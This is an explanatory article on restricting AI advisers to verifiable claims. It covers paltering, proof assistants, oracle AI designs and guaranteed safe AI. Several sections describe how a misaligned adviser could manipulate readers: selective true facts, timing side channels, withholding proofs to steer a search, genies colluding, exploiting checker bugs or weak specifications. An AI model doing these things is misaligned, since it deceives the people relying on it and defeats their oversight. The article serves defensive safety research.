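# Restricting AI advice to verifiable claims as a defense against manipulation

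## What it means to restrict an AI adviser to verifiable claims

Restricting an AI adviser to verifiable claims means passing on to the reader only the claims that a checker can confirm without trusting the adviser. The checker might be a program, a fixed procedure or a person with the right document open, and the reader might be a person or another AI system. The restriction doesn't limit what the adviser can work out. It is a proposed defense against manipulation by an AI system that may come to know far more than the people who rely on it and may have aims that differ from theirs. Mathematicians already use software that accepts or rejects a proof no matter who wrote it, and researchers have proposed extending the practice to engineering designs, tax answers and quotations from long texts.

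Suppose a 60-year-old client, comparing places to put retirement savings, asks an AI adviser about a fund. The adviser has six facts. The fund returned 8.2% a year over the last three years, paid a distribution in 11 of the last 12 quarters and holds 140 securities across 9 sectors. Its largest one-year fall in the last decade was 18%, its expenses are 1.45%, and its cheaper share class requires investors to stay for two years. The adviser mentions only the return, the distributions and the 140 securities. All of this is true, but the client comes away picturing a steady, diversified income fund, unaware that $100,000 in it could have become $82,000 within a year. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses this client and these six facts in a benchmark of true but lopsided summaries; the three-fact answer is invented.

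The restriction would have allowed that answer, since anyone can confirm all three facts from the fund's documents. It might well have blocked better advice of the kind the client wanted, such as "This fund is too risky for someone your age with no other savings," because no document or calculation settles that claim. Any version of the proposal therefore raises two questions. One is coverage, the share of useful advice that the adviser can still give without unverifiable claims. The other is selection, because the adviser still chooses which verified claims to show and in what order, and may be able to steer the reader that way.

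### Persuasion, manipulation and paltering

An adviser can change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call an output rationally persuasive when it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behavior, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same kinds of effect, but by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decisions. They treat deception, which plants a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Playing on someone's fears can manipulate them without planting a false belief.

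The form of deception that matters most here is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively failing to mention something relevant. The adviser in the example paltered by combining three facts that together suggest safety. It would have lied by omission if it had never mentioned the fund's losses because nobody asked about the fund.

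With people, the idea usually includes knowledge. Rogers said in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that the communicator "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". It is an open question whether a language model knows it is doing this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue for treating AI systems as agents with an effective intent and effective beliefs, while Giannouris and colleagues measure only how a model's treatment of the facts changes when it has a goal. A defense doesn't need to settle this question, because the client's money is at the same risk either way.

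The 8.2% return is a relevant fact and part of rational persuasion when the answer also gives the 18% fall and the expenses, but in the three-fact answer it helps misrepresent the fund. The sentence and its certificate, the proof or record that the checker examines, are the same in both answers. A checker that examines claims one at a time therefore cannot distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, however accurate it is, because the difference depends on the surrounding claims and the reader's circumstances.

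Wording causes a similar problem even when no facts are missing. Giannouris and colleagues print two summaries of the same health insurance plan, one written by a model with neutral instructions and the other by the model playing an enrollment specialist whose program wanted more families to sign up. Both cover all six supplied facts, as did more than nine in ten of the goal-driven summaries in the benchmark. But the sales version describes an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and the refusal to cover out-of-network care outside listed emergencies as an "emergency safety net". It also says this restriction keeps premiums low, which the supplied facts don't support. A claim checker would usefully remove the line about premiums, but it has no obvious ground for removing "just". A stricter filter could allow only bare figures in a fixed format, but that would further limit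 what the adviser could tell people, and the adviser would still control the order of the figures.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on health while shaming the client's body. They also point out that rational persuasion can do harm. Someone may follow excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Honest, verified advice can therefore go badly wrong when the reader lacks a relevant fact, even if nobody is manipulating them.

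### Three grades of checking

"Verifiable" covers checks of very different strength. In the strictest, a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step of a formal proof, for example a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. If the software accepts the proof, the reader has to trust only the checking program and the statement of the theorem.

The next level down is a claim computed from data that both sides accept. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles, and asks which of three models is the cheapest that has one. The shop's table lists a HEPA filter for model A at $363 and model C at $302, but gives no filter type for model B at $268. A few lines of code return model C. The chatbot, after training on human feedback, recommended B as the cheapest option that "may" meet the requirement. A program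 comparing prices would confirm that B is the cheapest of the three, but the customer had asked for the cheapest model with a HEPA filter. The customer therefore has to trust both the table and the choice of what to compute from it.

The weakest standard of verification accepts a quotation or source that a person can look up, such as the 1.45% expense ratio with a page reference to the fund's prospectus. The reader then has to trust whoever wrote the prospectus, and has to be patient enough to open it and check that the quoted passage means the same thing in context. But weaker standards cover more subjects, and quotations can support claims in history, medicine, law and most other fields where people want advice and formal proofs are rarely possible.

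### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Restricting an adviser to verifiable claims is useful mainly when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, and often it takes far less. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a person a while, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a phone can do instantly. Finding those primes from their product by trying one divisor after another would mean testing candidates up to roughly 10<sup>100</sup>. Faster methods exist, but no published method for an ordinary computer finds the factors with anywhere near as little work as it takes to check them.

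The two factors are a certificate, whether they came from a superhuman adviser or a lucky guess. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook mentions similar certificates for optimization problems, equations and prime numbers, and notes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can tell which 10% is wrong. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, also relies on proofs being easier to check than to find.

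Factoring makes this restriction look better than it usually would, because a number has only one prime factorization, so the adviser can't choose among answers and can only answer or refuse. Few questions have an answer of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, considered building a mathematics benchmark from problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a computer can check quickly. It objected that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and that even for problems that fit the format, the checks accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Epoch AI therefore states each conjecture in Lean and requires a formal proof of the conjecture or its negation.

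### How a proof assistant works

Someone states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns the tactics into a single program, the proof term, and passes only the proof term to a small component called the kernel.

A program can be a proof because Lean treats a statement as a type, which specifies what kind of thing the program must produce. A proof of "A implies B" is a program that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. In the small theorem above, the rule of transitivity takes a proof that a ≤ b and a proof that b ≤ c, and returns a proof that a ≤ c. If the adviser gives the rule two proofs that b ≤ c, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the term. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the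 kernel only checks whether a given term has a given type, and its roughly 5,000 lines of C++ are few enough for people to audit.

Only the kernel, which checks the proof, has to be reliable. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* that the kernel will reject an invalid proof produced by faulty automation, and the same holds for one from an AI system with bad intentions. The kernel itself could have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends replaying proofs in separately written checkers, which would ideally not share the same mistakes. Cook thinks the danger is remote, since a false result would get through only if the mistake in the AI's proof happened to coincide with an undiscovered bug in the software. That argument is persuasive for accidental mistakes, but less so for an adviser that deliberately searches for such a bug.

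The reference manual for the proof assistant Lean distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For ordinary work, a pair of blue ticks in the editor is enough. A stricter check lists the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes custom axioms and uses of "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. For the most hostile cases, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The reader writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the adviser's proof inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the reader's file. This check still assumes, among other things, that the reader's file contains no human error or misleading presentation of the statement.

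### What a correct proof leaves open

Most of the problems come from that last assumption. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel checks proofs but not statements. A proof establishes that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but the statement may still mistranslate what the reader meant, be irrelevant, or leave out something important.

Avigad and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate bad translation. A theorem that "mul x y" always equals "mul y x" shows that the order of multiplication doesn't matter only if "mul" really stands for multiplication. If someone had defined it as addition by mistake, the kernel would still accept the theorem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems in formal language, uses the word "misformalization" for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one.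 This can happen because a clear text was translated badly, or because the text itself left out details or didn't say what its author meant. Problem 728, one of many that Paul Erdős left behind, was vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that an AI-assisted solution settled one reading of it before anyone was sure that reading was the intended one. Participants in an online forum then identified the intended reading, and the AI systems produced a formal proof for it in early January 2026.

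Even an accurately translated theorem can be irrelevant. While working on Amazon's drone program, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software. Its guarantee held for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance if objects flew that predictably.

A proved theorem can also leave out something the reader needs to know. Avigad and colleagues verified part of a system that certifies, for use on a blockchain, that a program ran to completion. They did not model the code that gathers messages from the system's components, so the correctness of that code is one of the theorem's hypotheses. They are open about this, and it can be found by reading the hypotheses, but someone who hears only that the system is "verified in Lean" won't learn it. Outside mathematics, the omission can be cruder. A correct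 proof that one insurance plan always costs a family less than another can omit a third plan that is cheaper still.

### Four questions for every case

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which no human reviews any proof. Review covers only whether the proof checker's kernel accepted the proof and whether the statement is the intended one. Those two questions are enough when the person who wants the result also decides what to prove. When an adviser's aims may differ from the reader's, it helps to ask what the checker examines, who does the checking, who chose the question, and who chose which claims to show.

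| Case | What the checker examines | Who checks | Who chose the question | Who chose the claims to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-fact fund answer | Figures in the fund's documents | The client | The client | The adviser |
| Model B as the cheapest vacuum cleaner | Prices in the shop's table | A program | The adviser, in place of the customer's own question | The adviser |
| The factors of 8,051 | One multiplication | Anyone | The reader | Nobody, as only one answer exists |
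| A Lean proof sent through comparator | The proof, against the reader's statement | Lean's kernel | The reader | The reader, by fixing the statement |

Better checking improves only the second and third columns. Even if the client replaced a glance at the prospectus with a machine-checked proof that the 8.2% follows from audited prices, the impression would be just as misleading, because the adviser would still have picked the three facts. Factoring and the Lean proof avoid this because the reader fixes the question beforehand, and the adviser can do little except answer it or decline. But this approach covers fewer questions, since very few people deciding where to put their retirement savings can turn that decision into a theorem.

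## An AI that only proves theorems chosen in advance

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes an AI that tries to prove theorems chosen by people and only ever returns a 0 or a 1. An adviser could hardly be restricted much further and still be used. In AI safety, "oracle" usually means an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. The two speakers, Alice and Bob, reach this design after Bob finds fault with several less restrictive ones.

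### Alice's restrictions and Bob's objections

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is only as safe as its goals, and if its builders get those wrong, it may pursue something other than answering questions. He also thinks the restriction gives up a lot. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other superintelligent AIs, and it's much less clear how one that only answers questions would. He says the restriction isn't worth it if it makes the AI only 0.01% safer.

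Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on electrons moving through the AI's transistors. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but he says it can still manipulate the human. When she promises not to tell it about humans, he says it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, but it could still send a signal by varying how long it takes to reply. She fixes the timing, and Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits.

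Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer, because the AI might pick whichever policy makes a future hostile AI more likely. He doesn't believe Alice's assurance that it can't coordinate with such an AI. In Alice's last design, the AI outputs proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF, a verifier checks them and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says it's useless.

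The policy question and the theorem each produce a single bit of output. The AI could recommend either policy at will, but it can't make the verifier output a 1 without a valid proof. The safety of the final design therefore depends on the verifier at least as much as on the small number of bits.

Alice's design never shows anyone the proof. Christiano gives a reason to hide it in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where he imagines a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter over the bottle's mouth. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, could also encode a threat that tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence, so the filter reports only whether a proof arrived. It accepts messages for, say, 10 minutes and always reports at exactly 10 minutes, so the genie can't signal by answering early or late.

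### How much 20 answers can tell

One yes-or-no answer separates two possibilities, two answers separate four, and 20 answers pick out one of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 values. The reader can use this to find the smaller factor of 8,051, the number from the factoring example. That factor must lie between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. The reader first asks for a proof that 8,051 has a divisor from 2 to 45 and gets a 0. The ranges 46 to 67 and 68 to 78 also give 0. Then 79 to 84 gives 1, 79 to 81 gives 0, 82 to 83 gives 1, and 82 alone gives 0. After these seven questions, only 83 is left.

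The same method can recover a whole proof, one symbol at a time, by asking whether any proof of this length starts with 0, with 1, with 10, and so on. Christiano counts two questions per bit, so a proof a trillion bits long would take about two trillion questions. He also describes a shortcut that takes about 80. The reader first finds the length of the shortest proof by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions because 2<sup>40</sup> is slightly more than a trillion. The reader then adds random conditions that the proof must also satisfy, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, and uses another 40 or so questions to find how many conditions leave only one. The filter can then let that proof through in full, because the genie has no other message that would pass.

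Many practical questions fit this form. An engineer could ask for a proof that a sorting program returns a sorted list for every input. They could also ask for a proof that a circuit with fewer than 500 gates can do the same job as an existing one, then find that circuit by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. A hospital could ask whether any rota for 40 nurses satisfies all its rules. According to a comment on the Arbital page, the oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions. Engineers already use SAT solvers, so calling the oracle "useless" can't mean that nobody would want it.

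Scott Aaronson's *The NP genie* describes a looser version that covers more real-world questions. His genie can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person who looked at it. He would ask it where the remains of Malaysia Flight 370 are, or where to dig for intact dinosaur DNA. Hints of "hotter" and "colder" would work nearly as well as a direct answer, since they allow the same halving of the possibilities. These answers are not theorems in ZF, though, and a person now has to check them. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objects in a comment that the plans that would solve climate change differ from the plans that people would expect to work. An adviser that only had to satisfy people could supply a plan that they expect to work but that would fail.

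### What a 0 leaves open

All of these searches treat a 0 as a no, but a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof in time. The theorem may be false, true but too hard for the adviser to prove, or true but unprovable from the chosen axioms. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with 7,918 states. If a certain stronger theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this even with the axiom of choice added. Even a perfectly honest adviser asked for a proof from those axioms would then have to return a 0.

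The adviser may also have found a proof and withheld it. Christiano points out that an adviser without a proof has no influence, because nothing it sends will make the filter output 1. An adviser with a proof can choose between 1 and 0. If people submit 20 theorems and the adviser can prove 12 of them, it can produce any of 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 patterns of answers, and every 1 in them will be correct. Suppose one theorem is that reactor design A meets a safety specification, and another is that design B meets it. If the adviser can prove both but proves only the second, the engineers may drop design A.

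Withholding proofs does more damage when each answer determines the next question. Suppose 1,000 of 1,048,576 candidate designs meet a specification, and the adviser has a favorite among the 1,000. The reader asks whether the first half of the list contains a working design. The adviser sends a proof if its favorite is in that half. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the reader moves on to the second half. The adviser does the same at every later step. After 20 questions the reader is left with the adviser's favorite, which does meet the specification. The adviser has chosen freely among the 1,000 without getting a false theorem past the checker. This wouldn't work with 8,051, because withholding a proof would only make the search fail.

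A commenter on Christiano's post makes much the same point and suggests asking only questions with unique answers. Another remedy is to ask for both a theorem and its opposite, such as "a design in this half works" and "no design in this half works". If both answers were 0, the reader would at least know that the adviser couldn't or wouldn't settle the matter. But one working design proves the first statement, while proving the second may take nearly as much work as checking half a million designs. Complexity theorists have found ways around part of this difficulty, including interactive proofs, in which the checker sends the prover random challenges and can become almost certain of a "none" answer without doing the search itself. However, the prover may have to do an enormous amount of work, and it can still refuse to take part.

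Christiano's own remedy was to release a genie that supplied a proof and destroy one that didn't. He would put each question to a new genie that cared more about its own release than about anything else. Commenters replied that the genies might reason alike and all withhold every proof except one with a harmful message in it, each accepting destruction so that a later one could take control. Christiano at first argued that a genie that cared only about its own fate would gain nothing from this, but he later wrote in a note added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Bob had worried about the same kind of coordination when Alice proposed asking about the two policies. The failure doesn't affect the checker, so a 1 still means that the theorem has a proof, but the reader no longer has any guarantee about the 0s.

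### Whether the proofs would be worth having

When Bob calls the oracle useless, he means for saving the world. Alice suggests that it could take mathematics further than humans would in 200 years, and he accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he asks how that would help. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and says its researchers have basically never known exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was provable, "except for maybe 7 days at a time". He thinks the oracle would put MIRI perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems.

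Many mathematicians describe their work in similar terms. *First Proof* (2026), which tested AI systems on questions from current research, notes that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out what the question is and building a framework for answering it. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes, needed Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton's equations for how they change. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, adds that much of the hard work goes into making sense of existing results. An oracle that answers 0 or 1 contributes little to that. Most mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it, so a 1 from the oracle would only have confirmed their belief. As a commenter on Christiano's post recalls, Wiles also made great progress on a broader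 conjecture, which others finished proving a few years later.

However, people have stated many questions that they can't answer. *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) describes how an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, after someone had asked about it. The conjecture is a statement about polynomial functions that took its current form in 1939. The result is impressive evidence that theorems chosen in advance can be worth proving, but Bob had already granted that.

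Yudkowsky would welcome a useful version of this design. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him from a debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He says that if aliens promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one hard conjecture, there would be a plausible way to save the world, and "I would pivot there!" He thinks a superhuman theorem prover with no goals in the wider world may be much easier to build than a more general AI, but he still needs a real theorem whose proof would help save the world.

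The post that quotes him proposes a way to do without one. It would use proofs in finance, computer science, materials science and other fields to make perhaps more than $100 billion, then spend the money on an international organization that monitors and stops dangerous AI research. The author admits to having thought much less about how to stop the research. A commenter replies that these are two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with a lot of money, and that a billionaire or a government could fund the second without any AI. The commenter seems right. The proofs would be useful, but no theorem in the plan would do the job that Bob asked about.

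Sarma and Hay (2017) make a more modest and better case in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. They consider an oracle for mathematics that works as one component of a larger AI system, and suggest joining theorem provers to computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas. One of their examples is the claim that n<sup>5</sup> ≤ 5<sup>n</sup> for every whole number n from 5 upward. A theorem prover can set up the proof by induction, which shows that the claim holds at 5 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The second step requires expanding (x + 1)<sup>5</sup>, which computer algebra does well. The combined system proved the claim, which neither program could have done alone.

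Sarma and Hay think such tools could help to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. Bob's objection is much weaker here, because engineers often know what they want to prove about a component, such as that it never writes to a certain part of memory. Ordinary computer algebra isn't reliable enough for this. Its general formula for the integral of x<sup>n</sup> fails at n = −1, where the answer is ln(x). Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI could exploit such flaws to manipulate its user, and they expect sounder components to give it fewer flaws to exploit. They present this as a research program and haven't shown that it makes an AI safer. They list yes-or-no answers and resetting the AI after each question as separate ways to limit manipulation, so they don't expect correct mathematics to be enough.

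### When the adviser suggests the theorem

Alice's last idea is that if the hard part is thinking up theorems, as Bob complains, the AI could suggest some. She asks whether it might show MIRI the form of a "tiling agent", roughly an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. This makes Bob very worried, because an AI that outlines a framework for building AI and proves something about it might smuggle in "some deadly trick of decision theory". The theorem could be true and the proof valid, with the trick hidden in the definitions or in some behavior that the theorem doesn't cover. More broadly, Bob objects that Alice has again given the AI a rich output channel.

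Even a little freedom gives the adviser many possible messages. Suppose people write 10 theorems themselves and let the adviser say only which order to tackle them in. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, more than three times as many messages as 20 yes-or-no answers allow. If the adviser may write its own 200-character statement using 64 symbols, there are 64<sup>200</sup> = 2<sup>1,200</sup> possible strings, though only some are meaningful theorems. A large number of possible messages doesn't make any of them dangerous, and a bad ordering of 10 harmless theorems mostly wastes time. But nobody can list everything an adviser might do with a page of new definitions, as a person can with one bit.

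The distinction between choosing a theorem and having one suggested is also less firm than it appears in the dialogue. Gilbert recounts in *First Proof, Second Proof* that mathematicians preparing research problems for AI systems rephrased and adjusted them to get the most out of the models, and that one problem became solvable once its author had phrased it suitably. People would surely do the same after the oracle returned a 0. An adviser that withheld its proofs until the wording suited it could then influence which theorem they finally asked about, even though they had written every version themselves.

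## Guaranteed safe AI: accepting designs and code only with a proof

Alice's final design shows people a 0 or a 1 and hides the proof. Engineers usually want the sorting program, circuit or flight plan itself, and they want to use it without having to trust whoever made it. A family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI would let an AI system hand over such things if each comes with a proof that it meets a specification, a formal statement of its requirements. This allows far more useful output than a single bit, but somebody has to write a specification that excludes everything harmful.

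### Proof-carrying code

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, a way to safely run programs written by strangers. The user publishes a safety policy. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof. The user's machine determines from the program's text what needs proving, and a small checker confirms that the supplied proof proves it.

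Suppose a program adds up 100 numbers stored in positions 0 to 99, and the policy forbids it to read anything outside that list. The program starts with i = 0. While i is less than 100, it reads position i, then adds 1 to i. The user's machine derives the statement that 0 ≤ i < 100 at every read. The proof is short because i starts at 0 and only goes up, and the program checks that i is less than 100 just before each read. If someone changes the test to "at most 100", the program will also read position 100, so the derived statement becomes false and the old proof no longer applies.

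Nobody has to read the code or the proof, so a manipulative producer can't use either to persuade anyone. But the policy in this example covers only which positions the program reads, so a program that returned the wrong total could still come with a valid proof.

### Replacing the stranger with an AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using the same arrangement with AI systems more intelligent than people. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People write the specification, with AI help to make sure that no desirable property is missing, and AI does the other three steps. Even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and a program of only 300 lines of Python can check proofs written in the language MetaMath.

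They would extend this to machines with "provable contracts", which are rules that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

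Most of the deployed software would not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. In the November talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests using powerful networks to discover new methods and then exporting what they learn as verified code. He points out that if a scientist found a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the method as a program and verify it, rather than put the scientist at the controls.

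Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export. He notes that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs. This comparison is suggestive but is hardly evidence about superhuman AI. The conjecture matters a great deal for how much advice this approach could cover, because doctors and financial advisers have so far turned very little of what they know about people into programs.

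### World model, specification and verifier

A robot or a DNA synthesizer affects the outside world far more than a program that adds numbers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a framework for such systems. The paper includes Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI agenda in the same family of approaches. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder where Dalrymple worked, published that agenda.

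The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

In the formal version, the world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because people may not know the exact odds. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt, to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and people accept the policy only if it falls in a permitted range.

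Each part comes in several strengths. The weakest option for the world model is to have none. Stronger options are opaque simulators trained on data, then models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved faithful to the laws of physics. The weakest specifications rely on human judges' intuitions, and the strongest would encode everything people might want in every context. Verification ranges from no testing to a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least a calculated bound on how much the verifier hasn't yet covered.

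A guarantee of this kind can be no better than its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps. The real probability may be higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The framework therefore works best for short plans or very accurate models.

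### One program from request to acceptance

One application that Dalrymple and colleagues describe is translating C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Suppose a water company wants to replace an old C program that includes a function for averaging two pressure readings by adding them and dividing by 2. The engineers write a specification that requires the Rust function to return the same value as the C function for every allowed input and to be free of certain listed kinds of security flaw. Their world model only needs to state that readings are whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 and list what an attacker can and can't do.

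The AI system writes the new function and a proof. The risky step is the addition, because a sum above 2,147,483,647 would overflow a 32-bit signed number. Two readings of at most 10,000 add up to at most 20,000, so the sum always fits and the two functions agree. The checker accepts the proof, and the company installs the function. If the AI had sent a function that divided by 3, the checker would have rejected it, however good the AI's explanation sounded.

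A few years later, the company installs new sensors that report pressure in much smaller units, with readings of up to 2 billion. The sum of two readings can now reach 4 billion, which no longer fits. The old proof is still valid, but it applies only to the old sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the world model's assumptions while the system runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Here the program could raise an alarm at any reading above 10,000.

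The same assumption can fail at the hardware level. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs relied on but did not cover. The paper proposes verifying the sensors, memory and processors too, starting with simple parts and building up. For DNA synthesis, the steps from request to acceptance would be the same, but the world model would have to describe how molecular structures relate to disease, which no engineer can specify as briefly as a range of pressure readings.

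### How well AI systems write verified code

The scheme also needs AI systems that can produce the proofs. In his talk, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean when a model received only a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 specifications and gave the models five attempts on most tasks.

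One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be a valid list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. In ordinary binary notation, for example, adding 11 (3) and 101 (5) must give 1000 (8). The model may choose any method of addition, but it has to prove that the method works for every pair of inputs.

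The three percentages aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because each language had a different mix of tasks. Dafny and Verus (the tool used for Rust) also leave much of the proving to automatic solvers, while Lean builds proofs from tactics. Tegmark mentioned a rise from 68% to 96% within a year on an easier task, in which the model only has to get an existing program verified. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached about 89%, which is fairer to compare with the 68%.

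Newer results vary widely. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a set of 946 Rust programming problems published in May 2026. The benchmark's creators report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92.18% of the problems, but when given the code and the specification, it supplied a successful proof for only 13.95%.

On other tasks, AI now produces proofs almost routinely. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested an AI agent on 100 software verification tasks in Lean. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and up to eight attempts per task, the agent solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules. The total fell to 96 under a stricter rule that excludes proofs with disallowed axioms, and to 89 when the same model ran at low effort. Users who don't check for disallowed axioms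 may accept a program whose safety the AI has partly assumed.

These tasks are much smaller than most software that people depend on. Experts have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort". Even so, the speed of progress suggests that finding proofs may soon be the easier part. Writing the specification will still be difficult, and better theorem provers won't necessarily help with it.

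### When the specification is too weak

*AxDafny* (2026) shows what a specification can miss. Its AI agent produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the competition's original tests, only 6 passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, while none failed for giving a wrong answer. The proofs did not cover speed, though the translation may also have slowed some of the programs.

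A weak specification can also make the proof almost worthless. If the binary addition task required only a valid list of 0s and 1s, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it. In a random sample of their benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others had never captured the description. VeriContest guards against this with deliberately altered test cases that a correct specification must reject. These catch mistakes that somebody thought to test for, but an untrusted adviser has a strong incentive to look for the others.

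Some gaps involve people rather than code. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A program could meet that specification and still let in an attacker who had talked an employee into revealing a password, because the attacker would then have valid credentials. They also recall that for 15 years the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have held throughout those years.

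### Advice that does harm through a person's mind

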